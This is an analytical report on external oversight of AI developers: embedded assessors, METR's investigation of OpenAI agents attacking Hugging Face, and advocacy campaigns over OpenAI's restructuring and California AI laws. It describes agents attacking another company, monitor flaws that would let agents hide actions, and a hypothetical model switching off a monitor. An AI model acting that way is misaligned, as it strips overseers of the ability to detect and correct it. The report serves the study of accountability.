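The company can also shape the result by choosing which questions the assessor answers. Suppose the researcher who wants two more weeks of misuse testing explains her worry to an assessor. If the contract covers only whether models obey their developers, the assessor may agree with her but have no authority to investigate. Limits on access can also weaken an assessment. An assessor who can't search the company's records has to trust whoever selected the documents, and may miss an incident that nobody mentioned.

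The effect of an assessor's findings depends on who may redact the report (remove text before publication), whether readers learn that text is missing, and who gets the full version. If only the executives get it, they learn more about their problem, but nobody gains any power over them. A board committee could use the same findings to stop a release, and a regulator could use them in court.

### Six days at OpenAI

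OpenAI let three outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. It invited the investigators back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, they received a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have seen less than a quarter of those transcripts.

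The outside assessors spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, and Korbak argued their case inside OpenAI, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It could afford to refuse a fee because it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

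The scope was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed to leave several questions out:

- how the agents' behavior arose in training;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how well OpenAI had investigated the attack;
- whether its planned repairs would be enough.

The investigators could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not whether managers should have stopped the tests earlier, which is what a board or court would most want to know.

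The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so they had AI agents read them and write well over 1,000 pages of analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but couldn't rule it out.

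Some of the findings are more reliable than others. To test whether their records were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and traced them back to the agents that wrote them, which is good reason to trust their findings about the overall scale of the activity. Their accounts of what particular agents were thinking are less reliable, because they often rest on summaries that nobody had time to check in full. The investigators argued that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help.

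OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators could tell readers whether the redactions had removed anything important, and wrote that they had not, except where noted. They changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on drafts. They also admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry affected some of their judgment calls, though they stood by their conclusions.

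### What changed at OpenAI

The investigation had little visible effect on OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI had stopped the hacking tests and shut down most of the work with the models involved before the investigators arrived. Their findings informed OpenAI's own report on the attack, but there is no public sign that they led the company to delay or cancel anything.

A less well-known review seems to have led to more changes. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using. The researchers had not verified the fixes,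 but if OpenAI did make them, they were an output in Schumaker's sense.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the assessors agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't reveal what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI had a good reason for some of this secrecy, because a detailed list of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it. A board committee could read the full list without that risk, but no public information shows whether OpenAI's committee did.

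### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish their main findings "without editorial control." The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this and give assessors "employee-like access." Within days, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence."

Two people familiar with the private negotiations, however, told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what assessors could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October,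 Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators.

The companies feared assessors would carry their secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the assessors at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and probed its public systems, though it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

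Both chief executives had made public promises that they couldn't keep without evaluators, which gave the evaluators bargaining power. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter that set out minimum conditions: control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### What Anthropic gave METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it had to remove.

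Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside assessors, and METR has the highest. Assessors at the middle level see less but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at the lowest level by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic also plans to work with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

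Anthropic compared the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison flatters the arrangement, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order changes and the bank doesn't choose them, while Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish. The scale is different too. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab. By the summer's LinkedIn count, Anthropic had more than 900 employees for each METR researcher.

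Still, METR has criticized Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. Another METR review, in November, led to calls for new regulation because it described how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models.

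Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review of a risk report, which would give someone other than management control over when reviews happen. It had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four groups that study the behavior or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

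| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records | Agreed questions, models and periods; interviews only with approved staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Described only as "deep access" |
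| METR | Unintended behavior in OpenAI's largest RL run; later, probably, its monitoring system | Versions saved during that run, records of training and tests, monitoring records | One run at first; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves all of these in advance |

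Apollo was the most specific about time and staff: six people for four months. ITPro and Mother Jones both covered all four agreements, but neither gives a team size or an end date for the other three. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team.

METR has the most freedom within its subject, because it can decide what to look for in the training run and change its plans as it learns more. But if it found something alarming in a different run, it would need a new agreement to investigate.

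The groups also differ in whom they work for in practice. Apollo will publish two reports. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to fix problems. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for over $5 billion. If so, Goodfire is probably not desperate for OpenAI's approval, but it is awkward for an independent assessor to evaluate a company that might buy it.

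### When an employee tells Apollo about a problem

Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that a model switched off a monitor during ordinary work last month, and that nobody investigated. This would be important evidence about one of the four claims Apollo is checking, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee, who may well decide to keep quiet at that point.

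If she is on the list, they can talk. What Apollo may publish afterwards depends on whether OpenAI formally confirms what she said (an attestation) or Apollo finds its own proof.

| Does OpenAI confirm it? | Does Apollo have its own proof? | What Apollo may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Not needed | The incident, without details that OpenAI redacts as confidential |
| No | Yes, for example a monitoring log | The same |
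| No | No | That OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |

In the last case, readers might learn that Apollo couldn't settle whether models had attempted subversion, but not that a model had switched off a monitor. A report full of refusals would look bad, but OpenAI might prefer that to headlines about the monitor.

The rule has a fair purpose, because employees can be wrong or pass on claims they haven't checked, as Sutskever did in his memo about Altman. Apollo can also look for proof on its own. OpenAI may withhold records for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to hide data or redact findings just because they are unfavorable. Apollo would need to know which log to ask for, and the engineer could tell Apollo that.

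The risk to the engineer is harder to fix. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm the incident, OpenAI learns that somebody mentioned it. If only a few approved employees knew about it, managers could guess who told Apollo, and California's whistleblower law doesn't protect her for telling Apollo.

### Is this employee-level access?

Critics said the program fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. An assessor who could read them might have found the warnings before the Hugging Face attack without anyone pointing them out.

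Mother Jones argued that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and sets different terms for each of them. The magazine isn't neutral, since its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account of the limits relies largely on announcements by OpenAI and the assessors. Mowshowitz liked the choice of assessors and was pleased that OpenAI was doing this at all, but he thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

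OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to interview people who aren't on the approved list and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally.

The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI started with a pilot, but not why Altman had promised employee-like access two months earlier, when there was no standard either. By November OpenAI could also have copied METR's proposal, published on 14 October, which called for private interviews with staff and openness about redactions, or Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced a day later. In OpenAI's defence, it took on four assessors at once, and Anthropic gives most of its assessors much less access than METR gets. Apollo described its pilot as a first step towards broader access. If OpenAI renews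 the agreements in 2027, advocates can compare the new lists of approved interviewees and off-limits systems with the original ones.

The accord doesn't explain how its other signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, should carry out independent evaluations.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

Developers still choose their own assessors, even when they don't pay them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies neither choose nor pay their auditors. Certain factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 of these factories and published it as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

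The economists randomly picked about half of the factories for a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. Under the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest people.

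Emissions at the factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other factories. This modest average drop came mainly from the worst polluters.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors slant their findings when the company they are checking hires and pays them. An assessor that refuses fees, like METR, may still be swayed, though less strongly, by its need for future access. The economists changed several things at once, so their result can't show how much a developer would gain from random assignment alone.

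Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's safety. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare readings, but no instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developer. The closest equivalent would be a second team that repeats part of the first team's work. That could have helped in the summer, when AI agents made mistakes that the investigators took a while to notice.

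The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could shut down factories, which probably gave owners a reason to cut pollution once the audits were accurate. Neither California nor New York has a comparable power over AI models. Random assignment also requires many qualified assessors, and few groups can examine a frontier model. A central fund would be easier to copy. Developers could pay into it according to their revenue, and a public body with technical staff, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could choose the assessors and receive their full reports.

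## Campaigns by outside groups

A developer has little reason to pay for assessors it can't choose unless someone with power over it insists. Campaign groups don't have that power, so most of their work is persuading officials, judges, legislators, investors or customers to act.

| Lever | What it can force a developer to do | What the group has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official with a legal veto | Change or drop a transaction that needs approval | Legal arguments and evidence |
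| Court | Obey an order or pay damages | Someone with the right to sue in time, and money for lawyers |
| Legislature | Obey a new law | A sponsor, enough votes, and a governor or president willing to sign |
| Shareholders | Usually nothing, because most resolutions are advisory | A qualifying shareholding and other investors' support |
| Customers | Nothing, though lost sales may change executives' minds | A rival product and many people willing to switch |
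| Ratings | Nothing | Consistent criteria and readers the company cares about |
| Publicity | Nothing | A story that reporters can check |

An official with a veto can be especially useful to advocates because the company has to wait for a decision. But American developers generally don't need permission to train or release a model, so advocates have to find something else that needs approval. In 2025, for example, OpenAI needed approval to change its legal structure.

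### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted a conventional structure.

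*Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware both had to approve the plan. OpenAI had just agreed to a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and NBC DFW reported that the company could lose up to $10 billion of that if it hadn't restructured by 31 December 2025. The attorneys general could therefore hurt OpenAI by delaying their decision.

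Three sets of outsiders tried to influence the result. The first was a coalition of California charities and labor groups led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity. In January 2025, it asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to make sure that OpenAI's charitable assets were properly valued and reserved for the public. California had required something similar when nonprofit health insurers became businesses in the 1990s. In April, about 60 groups filed a formal petition that obliged Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The foundation's chief executive, Fred Blackwell, told KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* (2025) that the groups didn't oppose all nonprofit conversions.

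On 17 April 2025, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote to both attorneys general. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), they asked the officials to demand an explanation from OpenAI and to stop the restructuring so that the nonprofit stayed in control. They wrote that no sale price could make up for losing that control.

The signatories' best material came from Sam Altman, who had told Congress in 2023 that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission. The safeguards he listed included nonprofit control, limits on investors' profits and a board with a majority of independent directors. The nonprofit would also govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The signatories compared Altman's list with the new plan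 line by line, and an official with no knowledge of AI could check the comparison in a few minutes.

The third was Elon Musk, who asked a federal judge to block the conversion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered a trial that autumn because she thought the public interest was serious enough. Bonta's office declined to join the suit, and Hinton said he was happy there was an effort without Musk to hold OpenAI to its mission.

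On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

### What the campaigners asked for and got

The settlement with the attorneys general followed in October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the original plan and is the main source for this table.

| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
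| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit control of the business | No | Can appoint directors and block unsafe releases |
| Mission ahead of profit | No | Only on safety and security |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Almost none | Yes, with 20 specific commitments |
| Majority of independent directors | Not promised | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| Limits on investors' profits | Not mentioned | Removed |
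| Nonprofit's stake | About $30 billion, according to press reports | About $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Charitable assets in a separate trust | No | No |

The former employees got most of what they wanted on control, but shareholders other than the foundation can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. They could remove a director who kept delaying models, although the foundation's own shares would make a two-thirds vote harder to reach.

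The campaigners lost on money and on AGI. Under the old structure, the nonprofit had a right to all profits above the investors' cap. It now has a larger fixed stake and the warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises at least tenfold. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the old caps or the warrant for outsiders to tell which arrangement is worth more. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public would benefit from caution.

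The charities' main request also failed. After the May announcement, Blackwell called on OpenAI to move its charitable assets into an independent trust with no ties to the business, according to San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. This conflicted with the former employees' demand, because a nonprofit with no ties to the company can't supervise it.

Some critics thought even the control that the nonprofit retained meant little. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Zico Kolter testified the next year that his committee had twice formally requested delays, which partly answers this criticism.

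### Did the campaigners cause the change?

OpenAI gave them some of the credit, saying in May that it had made the decision after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking with both attorneys general. Ten days later, though, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the charities' petition advanced "serious misconceptions." A company would also prefer to attribute such a decision to community input than to say that two officials had forced it.

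The officials had started work before the letters arrived. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024. The Markup (2025) reported that Bonta's office had already sent OpenAI questions due by 8 January, three weeks before the charities first wrote to him. The Delaware Department of Justice said that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and that nonprofit control had been one of Jennings's aims from the beginning. She had an obvious interest in describing it that way after a successful negotiation, but unlike the campaigners, she held a veto.

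Musk may have unintentionally helped keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI. In February 2025, he led a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special powers to fend off a hostile takeover. The board was therefore already considering a form of nonprofit control two months before the former employees wrote, for a reason unrelated to safety. The judge's offer of an autumn trial also created a risk that OpenAI would be in court just before its funding deadline.

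The concession seems to have hurt OpenAI less than its December announcement implied. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. OpenAI gave up the part of its plan that mattered most to the attorneys general, but it still ended the profit caps. That change mattered most to investors, who had reportedly made their funding conditional on it.

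The campaigners may have helped get OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, into the settlement. In the Charter, the company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The campaigners had asked in the April letter what would happen to that promise, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later called the Charter one of the key concessions the office had won. But the Charter was already famous, so the office may have thought of it independently. The concession is also limited, since the text published by the California Attorney General only requires the company to publish the Charter.

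The attorneys general were probably necessary for the change, and the campaigners probably helped. The campaigners gave the two busy offices free legal research and a list of safeguards in Altman's own words. They also made it certain that a quiet approval would make news. Only the correspondence between the officials and OpenAI before 5 May would show how much difference this made, and it isn't public.

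Bonta had his own aims. The first term in California's agreement is that OpenAI's headquarters will stay in the state. When campaigners rely on an official, the official may trade their demands for something else.

In the lawsuit he lost in May 2026, Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He said he would appeal, and an antitrust question remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers had used the suit to subpoena several nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation and the youth-led advocacy group Encode, partly to find out whether Musk was funding them. Encode said he wasn't, though it had filed a brief supporting his request to block the conversion. Answering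 such a subpoena requires lawyers, which is a burden for a small group even if it has nothing to hide.

### Why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed

Encode was also campaigning for a California law at the time. Its first attempt, SB 1047, passed both houses of the legislature by wide margins in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature hasn't overridden a veto in more than 40 years, so his veto ended that attempt. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and Encode and Economic Security California sponsored them.

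SB 1047 would have put much more pressure on developers' safety decisions than SB 53 does. It would have barred them from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and undergo an outside compliance audit every year. If a model caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a later violation. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their safety rules, follow them and report certain incidents. A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote.

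OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Hinton, Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former AI company employees supported it. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, and the other large developers opposed it much less strongly than they had SB 1047.

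SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in how much it demanded and who opposed it. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't explain well why he signed SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and might give the public false confidence while smaller ones caused harm. But SB 53 also covers only models trained with huge amounts of computing, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

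When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became one of Anthropic's trustees. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more openness, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and outside verification. Three weeks later, Wiener added new duties to SB 53 and presented them as following the report. It was hard for Newsom to reject a bill that carried out much of the advice he had requested. The report also gave him political cover, because the industry could not easily dismiss advice from one of SB 1047's best-known critics.

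Campaigners can see this as a success because they got the first American law on frontier safety, and California still sued OpenAI under older laws. They can also see it as a warning, because to get the new law they gave up the rule that would have let a court consider whether a model was too dangerous to release.

### Industry money in elections

Companies and investors also campaign, and they can spend far more. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), wants one national set of rules in place of state laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in his own name. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta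 was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections through its own groups.

The strategy had already worked for the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, crypto companies spent more than $130 million through the Fairshake network, including about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry who then lost his seat. Some of the same people helped set up Leading the Future. Such spending can also influence politicians it doesn't target, because a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill can see what happened to Brown. This effect is almost impossible to measure because it would consist of bills that were never introduced.

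In November 2025, Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the act. She signed it the next month, after insisting on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The campaign against Bores may have helped her weaken the act, though she had her own reasons to want the two states' laws to match.

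In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The donation made campaign funding less one-sided, but it left safety advocates relying on a developer with commercial interests in the rules. Super PACs had to report their spending on the November 2026 elections to the Federal Election Commission by early December, and those filings are the best source for the final totals.

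### Shareholder votes at Alphabet and Meta

Under the rules in force in 2024, an investor who had held $2,000 of a company's stock for three years could put a proposal to its annual meeting. That year, the investment firm Arjuna Capital and its allies used shareholder proposals to ask Alphabet and Meta to report annually on the risks of misinformation from generative AI and on what they were doing about it. Both boards opposed the proposals.

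The proposal received 17.6% of the vote at Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about 51% of the votes, and 16.7% at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds 60%. If the founders voted against it and every other shareholder took part, it won about 36% of the remaining votes at Alphabet and about 42% at Meta. Apple's shares all carry equal votes, and a proposal for an AI report got 37.5% there the same year.

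Support of around 40% for a shareholder proposal worries most boards, because large investors may vote against directors next. Alphabet's and Meta's directors don't have to worry about that while the founders support them. The proposals also asked only for reports, and publishing a report on misinformation is a much smaller step than delaying a model. Even a majority vote wouldn't have bound the directors.

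Shareholder proposals still let advocates get information with few resources. A board that opposes a proposal has to explain why in the company's public proxy statement, and lawyers check the explanation. Advocates can later compare it with what the company did.

### A late safety report and public scorecards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had promised governments that it would be open about how it assessed risks and about any role outsiders played in testing.

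In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking that promise. PauseAI, which wants a halt to frontier development, organized the letter. The signatories asked Google to say when a model counts as deployed, set a timetable for publishing safety reports and name the government bodies and outside groups that test its models. Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments. Google had called the March version experimental, and the Seoul text gave no number of days for publishing a report, so the parliamentarians couldn't show a clear breach. They also had no legal power over the release.

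Google published safety documents on the day it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November. This fits what the letter asked for, but no public evidence shows that the letter was the cause. Google had also faced months of criticism from journalists and researchers, and the EU's new duties had started in August.

Scorecards apply this kind of pressure to many companies at once. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades developers on matters such as risk assessment and governance. In December 2024, OpenAI got a D+ and Meta an F. A year later, OpenAI got a C+, the same as Anthropic, and Meta got a D. The institute changed the criteria and the list of companies in between, so the better grades aren't proof of better conduct. A company can also raise its grade by publishing a policy it already had, which is useful to outsiders but doesn't by itself make any model safer.

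The clearest change after outside tracking came at xAI. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, which was tracking such promises, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI published the final version in August. By then it had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, which requires a framework, so the law is at least as good an explanation for the publication as embarrassment over the missed deadline.

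### When boycotts win concessions

The sociologist Brayden King studied a larger set of campaigns in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). He collected well over 100 boycotts of US companies that major newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005, and checked whether each company publicly conceded anything. Most didn't, but companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of media attention and when their reputation or sales had already been falling.

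Media attention seems to matter more than lost customers, since few boycotts noticeably reduce sales. Another study, by King and Sarah Soule, found that protests between 1962 and 1990 were followed by small drops in the target's share price. King's sample of boycotts leaves out those that no major newspaper mentioned, so the success rate across all boycotts is probably even lower. He also counted public concessions as successes, though a company may later fail to carry them out.

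These findings suggest that a campaign is most likely to succeed just after a scandal. The reaction to OpenAI's Pentagon agreement in February 2026 is consistent with this. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions, and the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day. Customers could easily switch to Claude, whose maker had just refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI amended the agreement within days, though its own staff were also objecting. A boycott over two weeks of missing misuse tests seems less likely, because most customers would never hear that the tests were missing.

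### A veto, a deadline and a checkable demand

OpenAI's restructuring suggests that outsiders succeed when an official can block something the company wants, the company is running out of time, and anyone can check whether it has met the demand. The other cases are a rough test of this idea.

| Case | Did someone with a veto support the demand? | Deadline | Checkable demand? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
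| OpenAI restructuring | Yes, on nonprofit control | 31 December 2025 | Yes | Control kept, profit caps lost |
| SB 1047 | No, the governor opposed it | End of September 2024 | Mostly | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Yes | October 2025 | Yes | Became law |
| Shareholder proposals | No, the founders controlled the vote | Annual meetings | Yes | Failed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro letter | No | None | Partly | Google denied any breach |
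| xAI framework | No | Set by xAI | Yes | Published about three months late |

The clearest difference between the campaigns that succeeded and those that failed is whether someone with a veto supported them. SB 1047 and the shareholder proposals had deadlines and fairly clear demands, but failed because in each case the person with the final say opposed them. A deadline helps whoever benefits from delay. In 2025 a deadline put pressure on OpenAI, but an ordinary launch date puts pressure on the people asking for more tests.

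Outside pressure can sometimes change a developer's decision without a veto. In 2024, press coverage was enough to make OpenAI drop its threat to former employees' equity, a concession that required little of the company and was easy to verify. The cases here are few and well known, and campaigns that fail quietly rarely get enough attention to be included.

A group that wanted the two extra weeks of testing would have no official to ask, because nobody in government has to approve the launch. It could instead ask an official to attach a condition to something else the developer needs, such as approval for a merger, a government contract or permission to build a data center. OpenAI's planned public offering may provide such an opportunity. The company must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before any charter change that materially reduces the foundation's rights, and the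 attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. Three weeks is a short time to organize a coalition, so campaigners would need their demands ready before the company gives notice.
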